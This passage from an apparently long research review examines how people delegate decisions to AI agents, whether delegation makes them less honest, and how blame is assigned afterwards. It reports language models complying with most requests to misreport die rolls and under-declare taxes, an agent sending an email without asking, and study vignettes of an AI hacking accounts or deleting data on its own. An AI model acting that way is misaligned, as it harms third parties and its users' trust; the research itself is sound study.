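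Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in a statistical model after watching it make imperfect forecasts. Hüholt and Szech's participants never saw the AI do anything, so they never saw it make a mistake. This may have made them more willing to delegate than people would be after months of using an agent.

Visible mistakes can't explain why Bigman and Gray's participants objected to machines, because they objected to the computer even when the patient, Jason, recovered. In another study, about a military drone, the difference in how participants judged a computer and a colonel didn't depend significantly on whether the missile killed a terrorist or four children. Mistakes probably affect whether people keep delegating more than whether they start. In the lottery research, people who won nothing were more likely to stop delegating afterwards, but only if they had used the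 algorithm designed to match their preferences.

People may be getting used to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) reviewed two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded less favourably to AI by 0.21 standard deviations, a small difference. The difference was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgements of how well AI performs. People responded worse to AI in transport and public safety than in business. Li and colleagues also report a small and decreasing reluctance in a review covering more than 119,000 people.

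The date of the study can't be the whole explanation, because Candrian and Scherer had already found a preference for AI in 2022. Still, older studies probably overstate how reluctant people are now. The articles in Qin and colleagues' review date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot that could write emails. These reviews also combine ratings, intentions and choices, so they can't be used to estimate how many managers would let an agent reject applicants.

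### Belief in the AI and confidence in oneself

Within a single experiment, people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy predict well whether they delegate to it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* includes an experiment with a simulated assistant in which participants either answered each question themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Participants could earn a bonus for doing well. After every question, they estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right and rated their confidence in themselves.

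People who estimated the AI's accuracy 10 percentage points higher had about 21% higher odds of delegating, while people whose self-confidence was 10 points higher had about 14% lower odds. Each figure holds the other belief constant. The manager's decision to delegate may therefore reflect how good the manager feels at reading applications as much as how good the agent is.

People's belief in the AI came partly from their general attitudes. Those who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation started a task expecting the AI's accuracy to be about 8 percentage points higher. Opinions also partly carried over from one task to the next. Someone who finished one task with a 10-point higher opinion of the AI started the next with an opinion about 3 points higher.

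These results concern beliefs that already differed between people or changed over time, so they don't prove that changing someone's belief would change their behaviour by the same amount. Bigman and Gray's surgery study is better evidence of such an effect, because the experimenters set the success rates. But it suggests that telling people how accurate an AI is may do little unless they can compare it with the alternative.

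### Regret when an agent acts without asking

People can be willing to delegate most of a task but still want to keep one step. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send emails, for five tasks with made-up documents. The students asked it to find a tuition deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work, and check which version of an assignment to submit.

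After each task, the students rated how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. For the email task, their trust averaged 3.10 out of 5, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks, and their wish to be asked averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good.

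Pochampally and colleagues define delegation regret as regret that an agent did something its user wouldn't have authorized, even though it did it well. Eight students had a milder version of this experience when they found that an agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them.

The email case is less clear than it sounds, because the task was to draft and send an email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. The agent stayed within its instructions, so the student seems to have regretted the instruction. People may not know which step they want to keep for themselves until they see an agent do it.

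The students also rated the email task as less successful than the others (3.70 out of 5, compared with at least 4.30), which may partly explain their lower trust. It doesn't explain as easily why they wanted to approve the email first. Pochampally and colleagues' explanation is that an email reaches somebody else and can't be taken back. Checking the assignment had higher stakes, but the agent only identified the right file, and the student could verify it before submitting anything. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

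The study included only 20 students, all from one department, so it is weak evidence of how common such regret is. But its findings are consistent with the experiment by Park and colleagues, in which people refused an AI more often when it would act than when it would advise. In the hiring case, the study suggests that a manager could be happy to let an agent sort four hundred applications and still be upset to find that it had sent the rejections.

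## Whether delegating to an AI makes people behave less honestly

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to shortlist applicants who will stay in the job for years, and the shortlist has hardly any young women on it. The manager didn't ask for that and might prefer not to find out how it happened. To get the same shortlist without the agent, the manager would have had to reject the young women one by one, knowing why.

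Some people who would never break a rule themselves might let an agent break it for them. If so, comparing the error rates of managers and agents leaves out one of the harms of delegating. It is also a problem for those who want a responsible human in charge, because that human may want the rule broken.

### Shifting the blame to another person

Economists first studied this temptation with human delegates. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could split 20 points, each worth about $2.40, either fairly, with five for each player, or unfairly, with nine each for A and player B and one each for the other two. A could also make B choose between these splits. Afterwards, one of the other two could give up a point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group.

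When A chose the unfair split, these players took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated the choice and B chose the unfair split, they took an average of 3.96 points from B and 1.31 from A. A could have guaranteed the fair split by choosing it, but mostly escaped punishment for leaving the choice to someone who would gain from the unfair split.

The students in A's position seem to have expected this. When somebody could punish them, 56% delegated, compared with 17% when nobody could. Delegating also left A with more points on average (5.93) than choosing the fair split (4.80) or the unfair one (4.73). In a version with ten rounds, the others continued to spare A, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

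Bartling and Fischbacher explain the punishments with a simple measure of responsibility, which is how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair split. In the main experiment, about 39% of all groups ended up with that split. Delegating raised the probability only to 40%, because 40% of the Bs who got the choice chose unfairly. B's unfair choice then raised it to 100%. By this measure, A caused about 2% of the increase and B about 98%. The other players, who had to guess at these frequencies, gave A about a quarter of the punishment. That is well above A's 2% share, but the measure still predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions.

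A machine may provide less cover than a person. In another version, A could delegate only to a computerized die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. When it did, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing that split directly. An AI agent seems to fall somewhere between a person and a die. (Experiments on blame have tested how observers treat people who delegate to one.)

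Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that people escaped some punishment by delegating to another person, even when that person could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Blame didn't shift in the same way to a delegate who had no choice and merely started a random draw. In an experiment by Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame*, people punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more when the spokesperson delivered the bad news.

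### Moral cost and plausible deniability

Many people tell the truth even when lying would be safe and profitable, so punishment can't be all that keeps people honest. People also don't like to think of themselves as liars, or to have others think of them that way.

Plausible deniability can make it easier to be dishonest, because people can claim, to others or to themselves, that they never asked for anything dishonest. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, cite an experiment in which 26% of people chose a selfish split of money when deciding alone. When the selfish split required two people to agree, 65% chose it. Either person could have prevented it, but each could tell themselves that the other had wanted it.

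How easily people can deny responsibility for what a machine does depends on how they instruct it. With conventional software, a manager who wanted to avoid hiring mothers would have to write an explicit rule to exclude them. The same manager could ask an AI agent to minimize future absences and let it decide how. Something similar may already have happened with rents. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage over an alleged price-fixing scheme that used its software. A landlord could have used such software to charge more without proposing price-fixing to anyone.

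### Four ways to report a die roll

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people behave less honestly when they delegate to an AI, in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. Most of the experiments used a standard test of honesty. Participants see a die roll and earn as many cents as the number they report, so they can earn more by reporting a higher number than they saw. The amounts are tiny, but cheating in this task predicts fare dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices.

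In their first study, Köbis and colleagues showed 597 Americans the same ten die rolls, which added up to 35. Reporting the rolls honestly earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Participants in one of four randomly assigned groups reported the rolls themselves, while those in the other three had a simple program do it.

The second group wrote a rule for each number on the die, such as "if the roll is 3, report 6". The third group chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program on. The reports were always true in one set, sometimes too high in another, and always six in the last. The fourth group turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program then altered the rolls until they added up to a total set by the dial.

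| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Honest if they had chosen at random | Actually honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | Ten true reports | Almost never | 95% |
| Wrote rules | Six true rules | Almost never | About 75% |
| Chose training data | One set of examples out of three | 33% | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | One setting out of seven | 14% | About 15% |

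A second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first study. Because nobody in the first study had a choice, its results can't be due to less honest people being more likely to delegate.

Köbis and colleagues think the way people give instructions matters because some methods leave them more deniability. Someone who writes "if the roll is 3, report 6" states the lie explicitly, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit states only a goal and leaves the program to determine which rolls to change.

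The explanation is plausible, but the fall from 95% to 15% exaggerates the effect. The dial had only one honest setting, so people who chose at random would have been honest 14% of the time, about as often as the participants were. Anyone who set it one notch away from accuracy also counted as a cheat. Still, the participants weren't choosing at random. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose maximum profit, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. The main results also held up when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of counting cheats, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

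Two other results fit the explanation less well. Writing rules offers no deniability, yet it cut honesty by about 20 percentage points, which the researchers hadn't expected. Perhaps it is easier to write down a false rule once than to look at a three and report a six. Also, about half of people delegated whichever method was available, though the researchers had predicted that more would do so when they could use the training data or the dial. People seem to have used deniability when they had it but not to have sought it out.

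### Asking a machine or a person to cheat

People usually instruct current AI agents in ordinary language, as they would an employee. Köbis and colleagues therefore had 390 participants write instructions for reporting die rolls, once for a human agent and once for a language model. By the participants' own account, about 25% of these instructions asked for at least some cheating. Dishonesty was about as common as with the written rules and far less common than with the dial, although a written instruction can be just as vague as a dial.

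One reason may be that participants had to write instructions in their own words, whereas the dial offered "maximize profit" ready-made. Some may also have hidden what they meant. Independent raters, who didn't know whether an instruction was for a human or a machine, thought 40% of the instructions asked for cheating.

Participants weren't clearly more likely to ask the machine to cheat than to ask the human, but the machine was much more likely to comply. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the person instructing them had wanted. When asked to cheat as much as possible, the human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, complied 93% of the time. The difference remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, so their wording didn't explain it.

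Even if people asked machines and humans to cheat equally often, replacing human agents with machines like these would more than double the number of fully dishonest reports. Delegation may also become much more common once it costs almost nothing. But the human agents in the experiment were strangers who risked only 50 cents by refusing. Employees who could lose their jobs for refusing might cheat more readily, which would narrow the difference between humans and machines at work. Delegating to a machine may also leave more evidence than asking a colleague in private, which could deter some people.

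People can also get dishonest results without giving any instructions, by choosing a dishonest agent. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants saw how various agents had reported earlier die rolls and picked one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber that had a similar result with human agents. People who had to choose somebody to share out money for them tended to choose whoever would give the least away.

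### Cheating on a tax

One weakness of the die-roll task is that the cheating doesn't obviously hurt anyone except the researchers who pay for it. Köbis and colleagues repeated the test with a tax. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of what they declared to the Red Cross, which most of them strongly supported. Each participant declared their own income and wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine.

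This time participants did ask the machine to cheat slightly more than the human. On average, they wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%. A difference of two percentage points could cost a real tax authority a lot of money, but it is small compared with the differences between the dial and the written rules.

Machines again obeyed the fully dishonest instructions more often, but the detailed figures, which Köbis and colleagues give in the working-paper version, change the picture:

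| Told to declare nothing | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agents | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Machine agents | 35% | 4% | 61% |

Human agents were no more likely than machines to declare the full income, but they were much more likely to declare part of it. Human conscience therefore limited the size of the fraud more than the number of frauds, which still benefits a tax authority. In hiring, this might mean that a human assistant told to reject all mothers would quietly let a few through, while an AI agent would reject every one.

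### Telling the model not to cheat

A company that sells an AI agent could add instructions to discourage cheating. Köbis and colleagues tried three messages on four models: GPT-4, the newer GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. The mildest message reminded the model that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. Another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The strictest forbade the model to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. The researchers put each message either in the system prompt, where a company normally puts its standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request.

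Without any of these messages, Llama complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating on the die rolls, and the other three models complied with 98%. Any of the messages made GPT-4 mostly honest. The other models, including Llama, mostly kept cheating unless the strictest message came at the end of the user's request. On the tax task, the models cheated less without the messages, and the messages generally worked better, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong than misreporting a die roll.

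The most effective message is also the least practical. A user who wants to cheat won't add a ban on cheating, so the company would have to add one automatically, and it would have to know in advance which kind of cheating to forbid. For example, a ban on misreporting dice rolls wouldn't protect the applicants in the hiring case.

These compliance rates are probably a poor guide to current agents. The version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, and the researchers ran the die-roll tests with these messages in December 2024 and January 2025. Developers may since have trained their models to refuse such requests. However, the oldest of these four models was the easiest to correct, and Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have put more emphasis on pleasing users when training the newer ones.

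The findings about the dial and the written rules should remain valid longer, because they concern what people choose and the programs behind them were simple. A model that refuses an openly dishonest request might still act on a vague one, since a manager who asks for fewer absences, for example, has not asked for anything obviously wrong.

### When people act more fairly through a machine

Delegating to a machine has also made people behave better. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch studied choices self-driving cars face between their owner's interest and everyone's. Participants cooperated more when they programmed the car than when they drove it themselves. The research involved 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision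 Making* (2019). Gratch told the U.S. Army, in *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, that the team had expected the opposite because earlier research had found that people act more selfishly through human intermediaries.

De Melo and colleagues think that people who program a car in advance pay less attention to the small selfish gain available at any moment. A driver about to let somebody in feels the loss of a few seconds, while somebody deciding how their car should behave all year can think about what kind of traffic they want.

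Fernández Domingos and colleagues found a similar effect in a game where groups must reach a shared target or risk losing money. Groups succeeded more often when their members chose or programmed an agent to play for them. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because a player who has handed over the decisions can't withhold contributions out of anger when somebody else gives too little. But the gains were very unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves.

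De Melo and colleagues reported in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (2018) that people also bargain more fairly through agents they have programmed. But this fairness may not last. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that people who had dealt with an artificial negotiator often changed their minds dramatically about which tactics they would let their own representative use.

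Programming a machine can make people fairer in traffic but less honest about dice. One likely reason is that the tasks reward different things. In the group game, everyone can lose if too many people are selfish, so even a selfish person who thinks ahead has a reason to contribute. In the die-roll task, thinking ahead only makes it clearer that ten false reports earn more than one. Selfish choices in the cooperation experiments could also hurt other people, while lying in the die-roll task had no obvious victim.

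The instructions may also matter, because Köbis and colleagues' dial let people ask for profit without saying how to get it. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving drivers a dial that runs from "consider others" to "save me time". If this dial increased selfishness as much as the profit dial increased dishonesty, vague instructions would be the more likely cause.

Delegating to a machine can also make the people who deal with it less honest. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite a study by Cohn and others in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. Dishonest participants also preferred to deal with a machine. A company that delegates applicant screening to an AI agent could therefore find that more applicants lie about their experience, even if the manager's own honesty doesn't change.

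Keeping the use of AI secret doesn't seem to make people worse off on its own. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants could let a language model decide for them without their partners knowing. They did so for 41% of decisions, but payoffs were about the same as when people knew they were dealing with a human.

### Do people feel less responsible?

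If delegating makes cheating morally easier, people who cheat through a machine should feel less guilty, or feel less that the cheating was their own act. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, and how much control they thought they had over the reports (their sense of agency). The answers showed no clear pattern. The researchers therefore infer from what people did that delegating makes cheating morally easier, and we don't know whether the participants who turned the dial to maximum profit felt better than they would have if they had lied themselves.

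Kirchkamp and Strobel asked about responsibility and guilt more directly in a laboratory experiment with 399 people in Jena, Germany. A person deciding alone could either take €12 and leave somebody else €2, or give each of them €10. Others shared the decision with a second person. Both deciders got €12 if they both chose the selfish option, and everyone got €10 otherwise. In a third version, a computer made the second person's choice, but that person still received the money. Participants knew that the computer chose the selfish option as often as people had in earlier sessions.

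People who shared the decision with another person felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who decided alone. Replacing that person with a computer made little difference to felt responsibility, much as in Hüholt and Szech's donation experiments. Responsibility differed by about two points and guilt by about one, and both differences could easily be chance. Selfish choices were most common with a human partner, less common with a computer and least common alone, but these differences could be chance too.

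Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment is good evidence that sharing a decision with a computer rather than a person does not greatly change how responsible people feel. It is much weaker evidence about behaviour, because with only about 60 deciders in each version, it could easily have missed a ten-percentage-point difference in the share of people who chose selfishly. Participants also shared the decision rather than handing it over, so everyone could still prevent the unfair result.

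Kirchkamp and Strobel point out that their computer was also completely transparent. Participants knew how often it would choose each option, and they couldn't give it a goal and let it decide how to reach it. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Köbis and colleagues' findings about the dial.

### Which features of delegation weaken restraint

People seem to ask for similar amounts of cheating whether they delegate to a machine or a human. When participants gave instructions in their own words, the amount they requested was about the same for both on the die-roll task and nearly the same on the tax task. Their restraint weakened most when they could set a goal without explicitly asking for a lie. AI products make this easy, but a boss who tells a sales team to hit its target without asking how is doing the same thing. A boss who delegates to a machine, however, may also lose the protection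 of a subordinate who objects.

Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do. They also recommend always letting people do the task themselves, perhaps by default. About three-quarters of the participants who tried both said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. That option would help least with a task like reading four hundred applications, because few managers will choose to read them all just to keep themselves honest.

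An employer could instead require managers to write down the criteria an agent should use, and keep a record of them. This should make some dishonest requests harder, but about a quarter of the participants who had to write explicit rules still cheated. It would also make agents less useful, since a manager who could list in advance everything that makes a good applicant would have little need for an agent. If managers still give agents broad goals, someone has to check what the agents do to reach them. In the opening example, even though the manager may not want to know, someone would have to ask why the shortlist has so few young women.

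## Who is blamed when a delegated decision causes harm

Suppose a newspaper reports that the screening agent rejected nearly all the young women who applied. The manager never asked for this, and the vendor had told its customers to check the agent's decisions. If readers blame the manager less than they would for rejecting the same women personally, delegating shields people who want a rule broken from blame. But readers might instead blame the manager for what the agent did. The manager may then be in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

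Experiments on delegated decisions have found both more blame and less. These results conflict less than they seem to, because studies usually measure blame relative to another version of the same scenario, and researchers have compared different versions.

### The questions behind blame

The psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues think people assign blame by answering a series of questions, an account they call the path model. An observer first asks whether someone caused the harm, and then whether they did so intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer considers the person's reasons, which may justify it. If it was unintentional, the observer asks whether the person had an obligation to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so. Someone who had both gets more blame than someone who lacked either.

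Delegating a decision can change how observers assign blame for the harm it causes. A manager who rejects young women one by one clearly intends to, but a manager whose AI agent rejected them after being told to minimize absences can deny intending it. Observers who accept the denial will instead ask whether the manager was obliged to prevent the harm and could have done so. The manager is still obliged not to discriminate, but their ability to prevent the harm depends on how they oversee the agent. A manager who approves every batch could have stopped the rejections, while one who only hears about them a week later could have prevented them only by restricting the agent or not using it.

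*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 199 Americans acting as jurors. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each person or company in a story had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. They then divided the fault in percentages. When the model ranked one party above another, participants gave the higher-ranked party at least as much fault in 84% of cases, against 58% expected by chance. When it ranked two parties equally, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of cases, against 27% expected by chance.

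The path model therefore predicts which party gets more blame better than it predicts how much each gets. It also leaves observers to decide whether a machine can have obligations or intentions.

### Leniency towards people who used a machine

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether delegating to a machine reduces punishment. At a German university, 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether to use their own answers or a delegate's to determine another participant's payment. For about half, the delegate was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The experimenters drew one answer at random and paid the other participant extra if it was correct.

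The participant whose payment was at stake could add up to €4 to the decider's earnings or take up to €4 away. Participants set these amounts in advance for each possible situation. On average, they gave deciders a bonus even for failures:

| Available delegate | Own answer wrong | Delegate's answer wrong | Own answer right | Delegate's answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | €0.73 | €0.83 | €2.03 | €2.09 |
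| Algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 | €2.38 | €2.70 |

After a wrong answer, people who had relied on the algorithm got 44 cents more than people who had relied on themselves, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.041). People who had relied on another person got only 10 cents more, which could easily be chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people escape punishment.

The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers didn't test whether the 44-cent gain was reliably larger than the 10-cent one. A rough calculation from their averages suggests that a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in five. The lack of an effect with human delegates also seems to conflict with Bartling and Fischbacher, whose participants escaped much of the punishment by delegating to a person. But their delegates chose to be unfair, whereas a delegate who gets a puzzle wrong has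 done nothing that deserves punishment.

The participants didn't treat delegating to a machine as careless, either. When the algorithm was right, they rewarded the decider about as much as when the decider had found the correct answer alone. This is somewhat surprising, because the earlier experiment in *Rage against the machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018) had found that people were strongly averse to letting an algorithm do tasks that affected others. In the puzzle experiment, 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could be due to chance. People don't seem to have delegated to get the milder treatment.

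Of the research Feier and colleagues cite, the most relevant to the hiring case is by Yochanan Bigman and others, who found that people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was. Less outrage could help the company, though it doesn't necessarily mean less blame for the manager who delegated the decision.

People may also use an AI to excuse themselves. In *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023), 391 Americans read about a Tesla owner who chose an "Assertive" driving style for the car, which then hit a pedestrian. Participants rated the owner's conduct from −50 to 50. The average was −32.6 when they imagined being the owner and −36.0 when the owner was someone called Alex. Those who imagined being the owner also thought the car had more agency (3.9 out of 7, compared with 3.5).

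Dong and Bocian interpret the agency ratings as people shifting responsibility to the car. But they asked questions such as how well the car could feel what was happening around it, and someone could rate this highly without thinking the car was at fault. They didn't ask how responsible the car was.

Their second study gives better evidence. Its 587 participants judged someone who divided $10 with a stranger after consulting an AI adviser called Delphi. About half read that this person split the money equally, and the rest that they kept $8 and gave the stranger $2. When Delphi had labelled the selfish split ethical, participants who judged that split rated themselves less harshly (−11.6) than another person (−20.8). When Delphi had labelled it unethical, they rated themselves more harshly (−18.2) than the other person (−12.9). People therefore accepted the AI's approval as an excuse for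 themselves more readily than for others.

*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025) found that people punished selfish behaviour more leniently if the decision-maker had received selfish advice, whether from an AI or a person. They considered someone who followed an AI's selfish advice more responsible than someone who followed a person's, but didn't punish them more. Measuring responsibility can therefore give a different result from measuring punishment, even with the same participants.

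### More blame for the human than for the machine

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about fatal crashes of cars with two drivers. The main driver steered, while the second driver monitored and could take over. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver swerved into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene.

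When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, by about 60 points out of 100, and it made little difference whether the driver was human or machine. But when both made mistakes, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine in each of the first two studies.

This gap came mainly from leniency towards the machine. When one machine monitored another and both failed, the machine's average rating was 68. The rating fell to 57 when a human monitored the machine and to 53 when the machine monitored a human, although the machine behaved the same way each time. A company that adds a human overseer may therefore get less blame for its machine's mistakes when the overseer also misses them.

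The size of the gap is uncertain. It was only 2.6 points in the largest of the five studies, which had 2,000 participants. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Franklin and others in which people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation tested.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people assigned more responsibility to a person who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another person. In four experiments, 1,801 participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. The team then did something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The story didn't indicate which team member was at fault. Participants placed the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where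 higher numbers meant the employee was more responsible.

Employees who worked with an AI scored 7 to 13 points higher than employees who worked with a colleague. Participants who imagined being the employee also accepted more responsibility when their partner was an AI. Minor harm, such as wrong file numbers that made another team work some overtime, produced about the same effect as falsified financial records.

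Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people believe an AI has less freedom to decide than a person. In the second experiment, participants rated how autonomous the two team members were, and these ratings statistically accounted for slightly less than half of the difference in responsibility. But participants rated autonomy and responsibility on similar scales, one straight after the other, so some may have marked roughly the same point on both. An experiment that varied how much freedom the AI has would give better evidence.

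### How much the AI decided for itself

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how people assign blame for money stolen from bank accounts in a story. In one version, a user told an AI to make money by hacking the accounts. In another, the user only asked it to make money, and the AI chose to hack. In a third, the AI had the goal of gaining more influence over society and decided by itself to get money by stealing it. The researchers also reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants rated the blame for each party separately from 0 to 100.

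| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human told the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Human told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI told the human to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| AI told the human to make money, and the human chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

The user got 37 points less blame for asking for money than for asking for a theft. This is reasonable if the user had no idea what the AI would do. But it also means that vague instructions, which made participants less honest in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, may protect the people who give them from blame. Carro and Lagnado described the user's request as innocent. In a real case, observers would have to guess the user's intent, and they might suspect that a manager who asked for fewer absences wanted to employ fewer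 mothers.

Giving the AI more freedom made no further difference. Users who set no goal got 49 points of blame, about the same as users who asked for money.

Reversing the roles showed that participants held humans to a higher standard. They gave 94 points of blame to a human who chose to hack and 74 to an AI that made the same choice. The difference was larger for obeying an order to hack, with 87 points for the human and 47 for the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse. They recruited the groups with reversed roles separately, and those participants were about seven years older on average, so the exact differences may be inaccurate. But age alone is unlikely to explain differences of 20 to 40 points.

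A further experiment added the AI's developer to the story. The company had either ignored the results of its safety tests or not run the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the theft. When the user had only asked for money, participants blamed the user significantly less if the story included the developer, even though this version also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised. Including the developer hardly changed their judgement of the AI.

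Users got less blame when the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. Participants seem to have split the blame among the parties, even though they could have given each one 100 points. A company with a long chain of suppliers might therefore be blamed less without having been any more careful.

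People's willingness to blame an AI may also depend on whether they think it has a mind. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) describes a study by Minjoo Joo in which people blamed AIs more if they saw the AIs' minds as more human-like. Nyilasy and colleagues, however, found that ratings of the AI's mind didn't explain why employees who worked with one were held more responsible. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people who thought the AI systems they used could plan or feel were at most slightly more likely to find an AI at fault. How much freedom an AI had to act predicts blame better than how human it seems, at least in stories about work.

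### When jurors can't blame the AI

A court can't find an AI at fault, because it isn't a legal person and can't pay compensation. Nguyen and colleagues examined where its share of the blame goes instead. Each of their 199 participants judged two of four stories:

- Criminals cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos to fake her kidnapping, and her husband fell for it without checking.
- A man with kidney problems followed a diet plan that a friend had got from an AI, and ignored its advice to see a doctor.
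- An editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI, which later leaked it.
- An AI deleted a business's data from a shared server, whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that offered it (the deployer) and the AI itself. Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI at least once. Participants faulted the AI more often for the manuscript (40% of judgements) and the deleted data (37%), where the company had contributed to the harm, than for the kidnapping (16%) and the diet (10%), where the company hadn't.

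Some of these participants treated the AI almost like a careless employee. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first" and none to the company, which hadn't been directly involved. Another also blamed the AI for the deletion, but pointed out that it could only delete what the company's settings allowed.

The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who had given identical answers about the manuscript now disagreed:

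| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant's new answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant's new answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant's new answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the company, just as American law usually holds employers liable for the harm their employees do at work. The second increased everyone's share in proportion, which is what American courts usually do when one of the parties at fault can't pay. The third moved even more blame to the user and the victim and reduced the company's share.

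How often blame moved to the wrong party depends on who should take the AI's share. If the company should take all of it, some went to the user or the victim instead in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%). Only the victim gained blame in 23 of these, only the user in 31, and both in 17. If everyone's share should grow in proportion to the blame they already had, blame moved from the company to the user or victim in 26 of 95 judgements (27%).

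The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame onto users and victims. The higher figure counts anyone who removes the AI and keeps the other shares in proportion, like the second participant. It also includes some judgements about the kidnapping and the diet, where participants had good reason not to blame the company. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some people may just have changed their minds, and no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list to check for this.

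When blame does shift to the victim, it can cost them money. Most American states reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault. If the leaked manuscript had cost its author $100,000, the third participant's change from 10% to 25% would have reduced the author's compensation by $15,000. Blame that shifts to the user can also hurt the victim, because a user usually has less money than a company to pay compensation.

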